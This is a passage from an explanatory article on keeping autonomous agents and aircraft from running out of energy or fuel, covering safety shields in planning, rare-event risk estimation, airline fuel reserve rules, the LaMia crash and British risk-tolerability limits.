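The designer can guard against this by adding a higher consumption level to the model, but only up to a point. If a leg of the slow road might need more than 10 units, about 43% above the original figure, the shield blocks that road too and the car has no safe policy. The designer therefore has to stop before that point and accept the risk of higher consumption. This is part of the residual risk, the probability of failure that remains after protection, including failures the model leaves out. A designer who sets a cap also decides how much risk to accept, but has to state it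 as a number.

### Errors in the gauge and the battery

The shield also depends on the accuracy of the battery gauge. Subtracting a margin of error from the reading is safe only if the error never exceeds that margin. With a margin of 1 unit, the car at the junction needs a reading of at least 8 to take the slow road. But if the gauge is accurate to within 1 unit only 99% of the time, some risk remains, and the designer must again decide how much is acceptable.

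Correcting the gauge doesn't solve the problem of an ageing battery, because the shield's thresholds are computed as if every charger restored the battery's original capacity. If the battery has lost 35% of that capacity, a full charge gives 6.5 units, and the car can't finish the second leg of the slow road. The gauge shows the shortfall only once the car is at the charger, and by then the car may have no safe way to continue. The designer has to lower the capacity in the model as the battery ages and recompute the thresholds.

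In the Manhattan experiment, each car's exact charge is always known and the batteries never age. The 100% survival rate therefore doesn't show whether cars would survive errors in the gauge or in the predicted range.

### Measuring a rare failure

A designer could estimate the probability of exhaustion by running the agent many times and counting the failures. If the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For a risk of 0.1%, this falls below 5% only after about 3,000 runs, so it takes that many runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%.

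Estimating the risk itself takes even more runs. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) gives the relative error of a simple count as roughly 1/√(m × p), where m is the number of runs and p is the probability of the event. The table's third column uses this formula. The last column gives the chance that an event appears at least once in 100 simulations, the number the Manhattan planner ran before each decision.

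| Probability of exhaustion | Failure-free runs needed to show that the risk is lower | Runs needed for a relative error of 10% | Chance of appearing in 100 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1 million | 1% |
| 0.0001% | about 3 million | 100 million | 0.01% |

The larger the possible loss, the more evidence a designer needs to justify a risk. An owner who would lose four hours to a breakdown should take the fast road if the risk is below 2.5%, and about 120 failure-free trips are enough to show that. For the rover that would lose a year of work, the break-even risk is about one in 88,000, and showing that the risk is lower takes about 262,000 failure-free trips. The agents with the most to lose usually make the fewest trips.

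The designer can sometimes estimate the risk by measuring what causes breakdowns instead of counting them. On the fast road, exhaustion happens exactly when traffic is bad, and ordinary traffic records show how often that is. Estimating the risk is harder when exhaustion requires several things to go wrong together. Suppose a car runs out only if three stretches in a row are slow, and each is slow 10% of the time. The risk is 0.1% if the stretches are independent, but 10% if the same traffic jam slows all three. In the Manhattan model, the hidden traffic state affects the whole map, so slow stretches tend to occur together, and multiplying their separate probabilities would understate the risk.

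Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *EARS-Info*, provide an example of evidence from testing alone. Their controller directs a team of robots that explore a city map, and a safety monitor checks each move before the robot makes it. A robot may enter a cell only if its battery holds at least

0.55 × distance to the nearest base + 5

units, where the distance counts cells along the grid and ignores obstacles. Over 5,600 simulated episodes, the robots had no collisions, entered no restricted zones and never ran out of energy.

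Mohsenzadegan and colleagues say that this is not a formal guarantee, and give three reasons. The way back may be longer than the distance in the formula, because the robot has to go around obstacles. The formula doesn't explicitly subtract the energy for the move the robot is about to make. And if the monitor rejects every move, the robot stays where it is, which may also break the rules. As an example of the first problem, a robot 20 cells from its base passes the check with 16 units of energy, enough for 29 cells at 0.55 units a cell. If buildings make the route longer than that, the robot is stranded.

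The robots may have avoided this because of another rule in the controller. It sends a robot home when its charge falls to 18 units above roughly what the return trip needs, measured along the actual route. This rule usually takes effect well before the weaker check would matter.

If the 5,600 episodes were independent, they would show with 95% confidence that the risk of an incident is below about one in 1,900 per episode. But the episodes reuse eight city maps and a single round of training, and the simulator has no calibrated vehicle dynamics. The result is good evidence about the simulator but little evidence about a real robot flying into a headwind.

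### What a planner's simulations miss

Even when the model has the right probability of exhaustion, a planner that relies on random simulations may run none in which the resource runs out. With 100 simulations, it misses a 1% risk 37% of the time, and it misses rarer risks more often.

Suppose that bad traffic on the fast road has a probability of 0.1% and that a breakdown counts as 10,000 minutes. The fast road's true average is then 20 minutes, so the car should take the slow road. But 90% of the time, none of the 100 simulations includes bad traffic, and the fast road appears to take 10 minutes. The planner would need about 3,000 simulations of the fast road for a 95% chance of including bad traffic. At the Manhattan planner's speed, that would take about six and a half minutes for each decision.

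Running more simulations doesn't always help a planner detect a small exhaustion risk, because under partial observability it must also estimate its current state. In the Manhattan experiment, both planners used a particle filter, which represents the agent's uncertainty with a sample of possible states. If an unlikely state drops out of the sample, no simulation starts from it. The shield avoids this problem by keeping the full list of possible states.

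To be more cautious, some planners minimize conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5%. On the fast road, one-fifth of the worst 5% of trips end in a breakdown. A planner that minimizes CVaR therefore takes the slow road whenever a breakdown costs more than 30 minutes, while a planner that minimizes expected cost takes it only when a breakdown costs more than 600 minutes.

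*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) adapts three planning algorithms to use iterated CVaR. In benchmark tests, the adapted versions had lower tail risk than the originals. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, apply CVaR only to the cost of the current step, across the states the agent might be in. They argue that expected cost can hide a dangerous state among harmless ones. Their method changes only how the planner calculates costs, so it works with any planner that minimizes expected cost.

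These planners can give extra weight only to bad outcomes that appear in their simulations. If none of the 100 simulations of the fast road includes bad traffic, the average of the worst five is 10 minutes, and the planner misses the danger.

### Simulating danger more often

With importance sampling, the planner simulates rare events more often than they occur, to catch dangers it might otherwise miss. It then corrects for this by weighting each result by its true probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

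On the fast road, the planner could simulate bad traffic half the time instead of 1% of the time. Simulations with bad traffic then get a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and those with clear traffic get 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. With 100 simulations, the planner estimates the probability of exhaustion with a relative error of about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 10,000 simulations to do as well. The relative error is the same if the true probability is 0.1%, because about 50 of the 100 simulations still have bad traffic.

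In a large problem, it is hard to know which events to simulate more often. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) treats the probability of failure as a value to learn, and changes the model's transition probabilities so that failures become frequent. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) turns the search for failures into an adversarial learning problem in which high rewards correspond to the rare events. Before the agent sets off, a designer can use either method to estimate how often a given policy fails.

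A planner that chooses actions during the trip has much less time. *LEADER* (2022) describes an earlier planner, IS-DESPOT, that simulates critical situations more often, using a distribution that human experts write by hand. An expert would only have to identify bad traffic as the critical situation for a car on the fast road, but writing the distribution for a car in an urban crowd is much harder, so LEADER learns it from experience and adapts it to the current situation.

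Importance sampling helps the planner see a known risk, but it can't correct a wrong model. The weight of 0.02 comes from assuming that bad traffic has a probability of 0.01, and if that figure is ten times too low, so is the estimate. An event with probability zero in the model gets a weight of zero, however often the planner simulates it.

### Shields built on ranges of probabilities

When the probabilities come from limited data, a designer can use a range for each one. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, do this for an agent that has to learn from an existing set of records and can't experiment. Around each estimated probability they put a margin of

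√(log(2/δ) / (2N))

where N is the number of times the action appears in the records, and δ is the accepted chance that the true probability lies outside the range. Their shield then assumes the worst values within the ranges. It allows an action only if, even then, the agent could go on to reach its target and avoid unsafe states with at least a required probability.

Suppose the records contain 100 trips on the fast road, one of them in bad traffic, and δ is 5%. The margin is about 13.6 percentage points, so the probability of bad traffic could be as high as about 15%. If the designer accepts a risk of 2% and the observed rate stays at 1%, the shield allows the fast road only after about 18,400 recorded trips on it.

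The formula requires especially large numbers of trips for rare events. Showing that a risk is below 0.1% takes about 1.8 million trips even if none of them fails, compared with about 3,000 for the direct calculation. The margin depends only on the number of trips, so it does not shrink for rare events, even though their outcomes vary very little. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges and say they chose this one for its simplicity. A designer concerned with small risks of exhaustion should use a method that gives tighter ranges.

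In tests on four benchmarks, the shield was combined with a method that improves an existing policy only where the records contain enough data. In most cases, the shield prevented the method from producing unsafe policies and improved its average and worst-case performance. The gains were largest when data were scarce.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) use a similar shield for an agent that gathers its own data. As the agent explores, the system counts the outcomes of its actions and recalculates the ranges and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for the next 100 steps with at least 95% probability. If no action qualifies, it allows those whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest.

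In most of the five test environments, the agent had about as many safety violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. But the finished policies sometimes exceeded the 5% limit, as in a test where an aircraft has to avoid another plane and 8.3% of episodes were unsafe. Assuming the worst about the unknown can make an agent less safe. Brorholt and colleagues found that the agent in this test settled early on an imperfect route. Because it had used that route often, the probability ranges for it were narrow and it looked safer than unfamiliar routes, so the shield kept the agent on it even when a better route might have existed.

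One of their environments, "crossroads", closely resembles the two-road example. The agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of failure. Each road takes 100 steps. In another, "gravity", the agent earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well that it must not fall into. The table shows the results, averaged over 100 training runs, for shields that looked ahead different numbers of steps.

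| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Gravity: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 50 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 19.36 | 13.2% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

At crossroads, a shield with a 75-step lookahead was no safer than one with a 6-step lookahead, because the danger was more than 75 steps away. A car can face the same problem if its last chance to recharge comes long before its battery runs out. An exact shield's thresholds don't have this limit because they cover the whole route to the next charger and beyond.

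Both methods assume that the designer knows which outcomes are possible and is unsure only of their probabilities. Every listed outcome keeps a probability above zero, however rarely it appears in the data, while an outcome missing from the list stays at zero. The ranges therefore protect against wrong probabilities, but they offer no more protection against omitted outcomes than a shield that uses exact probabilities.

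An agent that gathers its own data also has to take risks to learn about them. Brorholt and colleagues let their agent choose an action at random 5% of the time, including actions the shield would have blocked. When they restricted these random choices to allowed actions, the agent tended to stop exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two environments it missed more promising ones. A car's designer can avoid some of this danger, because other drivers' journeys show how often the fast road is congested. But those journeys don't show how much energy this car would use in congestion, so the designer has to test that with a charger within reach.

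## How much speed protection costs

A designer needs to know how much extra time it takes to avoid exhaustion, as well as how probable exhaustion is. In the example of the two roads, avoiding it takes six extra minutes. The extra time is harder to measure in an experiment, because a shielded agent can be slow for reasons unrelated to the risk it avoids. Its planner may choose a needlessly slow policy from the safe ones, or its shield may block safe actions.

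### Three sources of delay

The gap between a shielded agent's actual time and the fastest possible time is the sum of three parts:

- The price of safety is the extra time that the fastest safe policy takes, compared with the fastest policy of any kind.
- Excess strictness is the further time lost when the shield blocks the fastest safe policy as well.
- Search loss is the time the planner wastes by failing to find the fastest policy that the shield allows.

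The same total can have different causes. Suppose the planner sometimes takes a wrong turning on the slow road, so the trip averages 18 minutes instead of 16. The table compares two cars that both lose time this way. One has the usual 10-unit battery and an exact shield. The other has an 11-unit battery, enough for the fast road even in bad traffic, but its shield keeps 1 unit in reserve and so blocks that road.

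| | Battery of 10, exact shield | Battery of 11, shield with a reserve of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest policy of any kind | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fastest safe policy | 16 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Fastest policy the shield allows | 16 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Actual average | 18 minutes | 18 minutes |

Each car takes eight minutes longer than it could, and a better planner would save two of those minutes. The owner of the car with the smaller battery can save the other six only by accepting some risk or changing the car or the road. The other owner can save them by changing one number in the shield, the reserve. Within the model, this reserve adds no safety, but it may still be worth having because it guards against consumption that the model leaves out.

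To measure how much speed is lost by requiring safety, a designer has to find two exact solutions to the planning problem, one with every policy available and one with only the safe policies. This is practical for small models but may not be for large ones. Blahoudek and colleagues point out that no polynomial-time algorithm is known for calculating average times in the consumption model, although there is one for finding a safe policy.

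Measuring excess strictness requires the same kind of calculation under both the shield in use and an exact shield. The permissiveness figures from Heck and colleagues can't replace this calculation because they are counts of blocked choices, not lost minutes. To measure search loss, the designer can keep the shield fixed and give the planner more simulations per decision. Any time this saves was search loss, though some search loss may remain.

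The Manhattan experiment compared a shielded planner with an unshielded one, so it doesn't separate the slowdown that safety requires from slowdowns caused by an overly strict shield or imperfect search. The shield was exact, so within the model it was no stricter than necessary, but the unshielded planner also lost speed to imperfect search. If it lost more than the shielded planner did, the difference could offset the slowdown that safety requires or even make the shielded agent faster. Running both planners with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 simulations per decision would help to separate the causes. A gap that persisted as both planners approached their best would be the slowdown that safety requires. But if planning time grew in proportion to the number of simulations, 10,000 simulations would take more than 20 minutes per decision, so the test would need faster code or a smaller map.

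The designer must also decide how to count trips that run out of energy. Averaging only the completed trips makes the risky policy look faster than it is, because the trips left out are often those that met the worst traffic. A clearer report gives both the times of the completed trips and the share of all trips that ran out of energy.

### Safe policies that differ only in speed

Search loss can be very large. The algorithm that computes thresholds also produces a safe policy, but it chooses actions by how much energy they need, regardless of how long they take. Blahoudek and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has two actions for reaching a target. One always gets it there in two steps. The other succeeds with probability 0.1 and otherwise leads back to the charger, so the agent needs ten attempts on average, or 20 steps. Both actions need 2 units of energy, so the algorithm picks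 one at random.

Their "goal-leaning" heuristic changes only how the algorithm breaks such ties. For each action it evaluates, the algorithm singles out one outcome as the way towards the target. Among actions that need the same energy, the heuristic chooses the one whose singled-out outcome is most likely. In the example, it always picks the reliable action.

A tie-break doesn't help if the unreliable action needs only 1 unit, because the algorithm then prefers it outright. The "threshold" heuristic handles this case by setting a minimum probability, θ, for the hoped-for outcome. With θ at 0.2, a 0.1 chance of success no longer counts as a way to the target. The agent then uses the reliable action whenever it has at least 2 units, and arrives in two steps. With only 1 unit, it tries the unreliable action, which at worst takes it to the charger, and arrives in 3.8 steps on average.

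The heuristic ignores unlikely outcomes only when they are good. The algorithm still checks that the agent would survive every possible outcome, however rare. It then repeats the calculation with θ at zero, in case the agent can reach the target from some energy levels only through an unlikely success. The agent therefore still has a safe policy everywhere it had one without the heuristic.

Blahoudek and colleagues tested the heuristics on an underwater vehicle crossing a 20×20 grid with one charger and one target. They assumed the vehicle always knows its position and ran each policy 10,000 times.

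| How the algorithm chooses among safe actions | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| At random among ties | more than 200 |
| Goal-leaning, no threshold | 51.27 |
| Goal-leaning, θ = 0.3 | 19.53 |
| Goal-leaning, θ = 0.5 | 15.00 |

With random tie-breaking, the vehicle did not reach the target within 200 steps in any of the 10,000 runs. All four policies are safe within the model, so the safety requirement explains none of the difference between 15 steps and more than 200. Someone who compared only the slowest policy with an unshielded vehicle could easily blame the safety requirement for a delay this large.

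The fastest policy almost always uses strong moves. The slower policies save energy by using weak moves, but they lose time to the current. A safe agent needs to keep enough energy in reserve to recover, but gains nothing by saving more.

The result comes from a single grid, and 15 steps may not be the best that a safe policy can do. In another of the paper's examples, both heuristics choose an action that takes 2⅔ steps on average when one that takes 2 is available, because they score each action by one good outcome and the better action has two. The user also has to choose θ, and a good value for one model may be poor for another. Blahoudek and colleagues suggest setting it above the probability of the model's most common rare events.

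The search loss in Manhattan might also shrink if FiPOMDP continued its simulations with a fast safe policy of this kind instead of random moves.

### Four ways of applying a shield

Sheng and colleagues (2023) varied the planner and the shield separately, so their experiments provide some evidence on search loss and excess strictness. They computed each shield either for the whole map or in parts, such as one room at a time. They applied it either by prior pruning or by backtracking, which extends the shield to the planner's simulations.

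Besides the refuelling task, they tested a robot that has to avoid obstacles and one that collects rocks, some of them dangerous. The planner ran 40,000 simulations per decision. The table gives the average return over 10 runs, with seconds per decision in brackets. A dash means the team could not finish computing the shield within an hour.

| Test | No shield | Whole map, pruning | Whole map, backtracking | In parts, pruning | In parts, backtracking |
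|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 6×6 | 979 (0.09) | 930 (0.12) | 968 (0.20) | 922 (0.12) | 969 (0.16) |
| Obstacles, 8×8 | 972 (0.14) | 977 (0.16) | 980 (0.19) | 963 (0.16) | 980 (0.21) |
| Obstacles, 9×9 | 974 (0.13) | 944 (0.18) | 962 (0.32) | 939 (0.18) | 964 (0.28) |
| Refuel, 6×6 | 861 (0.84) | 796 (0.14) | 940 (0.53) | 913 (0.14) | 918 (0.53) |
| Refuel, 9×9 | 742 (1.19) | −262 (1.36) | 905 (0.81) | −260 (1.41) | 761 (0.81) |
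| Refuel, 12×12 | −199 (1.54) | – | – | −248 (1.15) | 934 (0.62) |
| Rocks, 6×6 | 1,001 (0.16) | 493 (0.33) | 1,021 (0.36) | 841 (0.32) | 1,062 (0.32) |
| Rocks, 8×8 | 1,013 (0.54) | – | – | 407 (0.99) | 1,092 (0.73) |
| Rocks, 9×9 | 1,008 (0.87) | – | – | −119 (1.33) | 540 (1.40) |

None of the shielded robots entered an unsafe state. The unshielded robot did so in every test, with averages ranging from 0.5 times per run in one of the rock tests to 192 on the largest refuelling grid, where each step spent idle with a flat battery was counted separately.

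Pruning and backtracking enforce the same safety requirement with the same shield, so a large gap between their returns suggests search loss. On the 8×8 rock grid, backtracking raised the return from 407 to 1,092. On the obstacle grids, it never added more than about 47 points, perhaps because the planner's mistaken estimates matter less when the task is easy.

Shields computed in parts can be too strict. Sheng and colleagues give the example of a robot that has just entered a room and can't safely go forward from the first cell. It can step back into the previous room and try again. Because the floor is slippery, it will eventually slide one cell further, and there is a safe route from there. The calculation for the whole map finds this plan, but the calculation in parts rejects the first cell because the repeated attempts cross the boundary between two rooms.

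It is unclear how much this strictness slows the policy. On the 9×9 refuelling grid with backtracking, the return was 905 with the whole-map shield and 761 with the one computed in parts. But reaching the target is worth 1,000, so if one more run in ten never arrived, that would account for at least 100 points of the gap. On the 6×6 rock grid, the shield computed in parts had the higher return. Extra strictness can't improve the best available policy, so either it made the search easier or the difference is noise.

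Shielding seems to reduce returns only slightly on the obstacle grids. With backtracking, the shielded robot's returns are within about 12 points of the unshielded robot's, where each move loses 1 point. On the 9×9 rock grid, however, the best shielded robot's return was 540, compared with 1,008 for the unshielded one. The unshielded robot lost only 20 points for sampling a dangerous rock, so it had little reason to avoid one. The experiment had no whole-map shield for comparison, so it can't show how much of the loss came from safety itself, the shield's strictness or poor search.

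Planning itself took about as long with a shield as without one. On all three refuelling grids, backtracking made planning faster because it left fewer branches to explore.

### Airline fuel reserves

Airlines protect against exhaustion with margins that are partly fixed by regulation. The main cost is fuel, since extra fuel makes an aircraft heavier and a heavier aircraft burns more. Lothaller, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Contingency Fuel Prediction with Explainable Machine Learning for Airline Operations*, describe three kinds of safety fuel that a flight carries on top of the fuel for the trip:

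- Contingency fuel covers unexpected delays, detours and weather. Under European rules it is typically 5% of the trip fuel, or enough for five minutes of holding (circling while waiting to land).
- Alternate fuel is enough to divert to another airport and land there.
- Final reserve fuel is enough for 30 minutes of holding at 1,500 feet.

The margin also applies in flight. In November 2012, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets flying standards, introduced new wording that requires pilots to continually ensure that enough fuel remains to reach an airport and land safely with the planned final reserve still on board, as quoted in the reference article *Fuel*. This works like a threshold level, the fuel needed to reach a suitable airport, with a constant 30 minutes' worth added.

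ICAO changed the radio procedures at the same time. Until then, according to *ICAO changes for minimum and emergency fuel* (2012), a leaflet from the international federation of airline pilots (IFALPA), crews had no standard phrase for reporting that they would use part of their final reserve before landing. "Minimum fuel" also meant different things in different parts of the world.

Under a European Commission draft of the 2021 fuel rules, a landing counts as safe only if the aircraft still has at least its final reserve, even if it touches down normally. The draft refers to "fuel/energy" throughout, and draft guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, makes clear that this includes stored electrical energy used for propulsion, so the same kind of margin would apply to a battery-powered aircraft.

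An airline can carry less than the standard amount of fuel if its national authority approves. EASA's draft guidance distinguishes a basic fuel scheme from a basic scheme "with variations", and the operator has to satisfy the authority that it meets the criteria for whichever it proposes. The airline that Lothaller and colleagues studied has approval to cut contingency fuel to 3% when there are alternate airports along the route, or to set it from statistics on past flights. Both variations reduce contingency fuel and leave the final reserve at 30 minutes. Australia's aviation regulator, CASA, also allows variations based on evidence or performance, according to its *Exposition and operations manual fuel policy guidance* (2025).

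### What unused fuel costs

In *Landing on empty* (2015), Ryerson, Hansen and colleagues combined data from a major American airline with public aviation and weather records. They estimated that 4.48% of the fuel an average flight burns is used to carry fuel it doesn't need. Carrying contingency fuel beyond what they considered a reasonable buffer accounts for 1.04 percentage points of this. On these figures, a little under a quarter of the extra fuel burned is due to excessive caution, and the rest is due to carrying the required reserves and the reasonable buffer.

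Later estimates, summarized by Lothaller and colleagues, give these costs in dollars. Kang and colleagues calculated that carrying unused fuel cost six major American airlines $1.46 billion in 2012. Hao and colleagues found that carrying 6.12 minutes of contingency fuel makes a flight burn about 22 kg more fuel, or about 3.6 kg per minute of protection. That is very little for one flight, but it came to between $121 million and $452 million a year for the domestic airlines they studied.

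Better predictions can reduce the cost without reducing safety. In *Quantile Regression–Based Estimation of Dynamic Statistical Contingency Fuel* (2021), Kang and Hansen used machine learning to predict how much fuel would be enough for a chosen share of similar flights, and estimated that this would save one American airline about $65 million a year. Zhu and Li predicted flight times between Hong Kong and mainland China and found that a cautious use of their method would save about 1% of fuel and a more economical use about 2%. But on a fleet of Boeing 777s, Kuts and Kovalenko found that statistical models did not consistently do better than a simple rule for reduced contingency fuel.

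Lothaller and colleagues carried out a similar study with a major European airline, training their model on flights from 2023 and 2024 and testing it on about 75,000 flights from early 2025. The airline's existing method dates from 1986 and assumes that deviations from planned fuel use follow a normal distribution. At the lower settings, this method provided more contingency fuel than it needed to meet its targets. The 90% setting, meant to provide enough for 90% of flights, covered 96.7% of them, and the 95% setting covered 97.8%. The 99% setting covered 99.4%.

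The new model erred in the opposite direction, but by less. At a setting of 97.8%, for example, it covered 96.7% of flights, so an airline that relied on the stated percentage would have carried slightly too little fuel. With either model, a flight that uses up its contingency fuel still has its alternate fuel and final reserve, so these percentages don't measure the risk of running out of fuel entirely.

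One setting of the new model would have cut the fuel burned in carrying excess contingency fuel by 11%, from about 2.14 million kg to 1.90 million kg over four months, and slightly fewer flights would have started using their alternate fuel. Another would have kept that fuel burn the same and reduced the number of such flights by 22.2%. The old method was therefore wasting some of its margin, much as a planner with a search loss wastes time, since the airline could have burned less fuel or had a safer policy.

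The method saves only about 3 kg of fuel per flight, and Lothaller and colleagues say it doesn't bring large savings in contingency fuel. They also withheld the share of flights that started using alternate fuel because the airline considers it sensitive, so nobody outside the airline can calculate how much fuel it uses to prevent one such event.

Lothaller and colleagues expect a larger benefit from persuading pilots to add less extra fuel. Pilots may load fuel on top of all the planned amounts, and an internal analysis found that they did so on 11.6% of flights but typically used only 4.5% of it. They usually add it because of weather and air traffic, which the existing method takes into account only indirectly. The researchers therefore show, for each flight, how far factors such as wind and past delays raised or lowered the recommended amount. They didn't test whether pilots who see this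 load less fuel.

A regulator could also limit the extra fuel directly. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Should Maximum Contingency Fuel be Regulated for U.S. Civil Aviation?* raises this possibility for the United States, where the rules set a minimum reserve and dispatchers load more at their discretion. Ryerson and colleagues also think that policies on maximum fuel loads could save far more than simple changes to how airlines dispatch flights. But a maximum could prevent a dispatcher or pilot from adding fuel for a risk they know about that isn't in the planning system, such as a likely runway closure. A maximum that allowed exceptions for a stated reason would keep most of the protection that extra fuel provides.

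### The LaMia crash

On 29 November 2016, a LaMia Airlines charter flight from Santa Cruz, Bolivia, to Medellín, Colombia, ran out of fuel and crashed in the mountains 10 nautical miles from its destination airport, killing almost everyone on board. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers that distance in three minutes, and a full final reserve would last 30 minutes.

SKYbrary's *RJ85, vicinity Medellín International (Rionegro) Colombia, 2016* summarizes the official investigation. The investigators found that the commander knowingly departed with much less fuel than the flight required and apparently had no intention of stopping to refuel. They also found that the airline's operation was generally unsafe and that its regulators did not supervise it adequately.

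The crash is poor evidence that the required reserve is too small, because the commander had already disregarded the existing one. In the consumption model, the aircraft took off below its threshold level for a direct flight, so an exact shield would have blocked that flight before departure. A refuelling stop would have added time and expense but made the trip possible within the rules. Aviation relies on crews, airlines and regulators to enforce the margin, and here all three failed. A shield built into a vehicle's software doesn't depend on the operator's judgement, as long as the operator can't switch it off or enter a false fuel level.

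## How much remaining risk is acceptable

A 1% chance of running out of energy on each trip adds up over many trips, even if it may seem small for a single one. Over 100 trips, the chance of running out at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A fleet of 100 cars faces that risk every day if each car makes one trip a day. A commuter who took the fast road 500 times a year would run out of energy five times a year on average.

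If the only harm from a breakdown is lost time, this repetition doesn't change which road is better. Over 100 trips, the fast road saves 600 minutes and causes one breakdown on average, so the break-even loss is still 600 minutes. But the average predicts the result better over many trips. A company whose cars make 10,000 trips can expect about 100 breakdowns, and the actual number will usually be between 80 and 120, so the company can budget for tow trucks.

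These figures are based on the assumption that each car's traffic is independent of the others'. If all 100 cars take the fast road at the same hour and meet the same traffic, there is a 1% chance that they all run out and a 99% chance that none does. The average is still one breakdown per 100 trips, but a company with two tow trucks can cope with one stranded car a day much more easily than with 100 at once.

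### Losses that later trips can't make up

Averages are less helpful when a single failure ends the mission. Suppose a rover has 16,000 minutes of driving ahead of it and chooses between the two roads on every trip. If it always takes the slow road, it completes 1,000 trips. If it always takes the fast road, it has time for 1,600, but with a 1% risk per trip of running out of energy for good, it completes only 99 on average. The fast road gives the higher average only if the risk per trip is below about 0.064%, or one in 1,560.

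At that risk, both roads average 1,000 trips. But the rover on the slow road is certain to complete 1,000, while the rover on the fast road has a 36% chance of completing all 1,600 and a 47% chance of completing fewer than 1,000. A space agency with hundreds of rovers could treat the two plans as equal, but an agency with only one would have no later trips to make up for losing it early.

Someone who reasons from averages can reply that the agency should average the value of the trips rather than their number. If the first few hundred trips produce most of the science, an early loss is especially bad, and the slow road is better on average. This is a good reply, but the agency then has to decide how bad an early loss would be, and it can't work that out from the number of minutes saved.

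When a breakdown can kill someone, many people think the time others save cannot make up for the death. Regulators have had to limit such risks without banning everything that carries them.

### Limits on the risk of death

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates workplace safety in Great Britain. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes three approaches to regulation. The first gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, which in practice means a maximum risk, much like a cap on exhaustion. The second compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, as the break-even rule does. The third requires the best available technology whatever the circumstances.

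HSE finds fault with all three. A maximum risk often leads to decisions based on unrealistic worst cases. Comparing costs with benefits puts no upper limit on the risk to any one person. And a rule that always required the best technology would make furniture makers keep their workshops as clean as a medicine factory. HSE therefore combines the approaches and divides risks into three regions:

- A risk is unacceptable, whatever its benefits, if it gives a worker more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of death per year, or a member of the public more than about 1 in 10,000. HSE allows exceptions only for special reasons, such as emergency rescues.
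- A risk below these limits is tolerable if it brings some benefit and is as low as reasonably practicable.
- A risk below about 1 in a million per year is broadly acceptable. HSE doesn't usually ask for further precautions unless reasonably practicable ones are available.

HSE calls these figures guidelines and notes that the upper limits rarely matter, because most industries do much better. In 1999/2000, about 1 in 21,000 construction workers died in accidents at work. HSE has a separate limit for major industrial sites, where it regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 per year. The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, also puts the tolerability of risk at the centre of its decisions.

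### A cap for the two-road car

To apply these limits to a battery, a designer has to convert a yearly risk of death into a risk of exhaustion per trip. Suppose a taxi company takes the same passenger along the fast road 500 times a year, and exhaustion is the only danger that counts towards the limit. Suppose also that each breakdown has some fixed chance of killing the passenger, for example because another vehicle hits the stationary car. The cap is then

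yearly limit / (trips per year × chance that a breakdown is fatal)

The table gives the cap for several values of that last chance. They are illustrations, not measurements.

| Chance that a breakdown is fatal | Passenger's yearly risk of death on the fast road | Cap per trip for a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year | Cap per trip for a limit of 1 in a million per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
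| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.002% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20,000 | 2% | 0.02% |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 200,000 | 20% | 0.2% |

If 1 in 10,000 breakdowns is fatal, the fast road's 1% risk of exhaustion is five times too high for a member of the public. An employee who made the same 500 trips would be within the limit for workers. If only 1 in 100,000 is fatal, the fast road is within both limits. The acceptable risk of exhaustion therefore depends heavily on where the car stops, and would be much lower on an unlit motorway than on a quiet city street.

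The cap must also account for other hazards. If the battery shares the yearly limit equally with nine others, such as brake failure, every cap in the table falls to a tenth of its listed value.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law requires the company to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, even when it is already below the upper limit. HSE's guidance for its inspectors takes this test from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a Court of Appeal case reported in 1949 about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The court weighed the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

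Six minutes of delay would count as part of the sacrifice, because the guidance includes lost productivity, such as when a guard makes a machine less efficient. But the test favours safety more than the break-even rule does, since the company can't reject a precaution just because the sacrifice somewhat outweighs the benefit. HSE believes the permitted disproportion should grow with the risk, but has no formula for calculating it.

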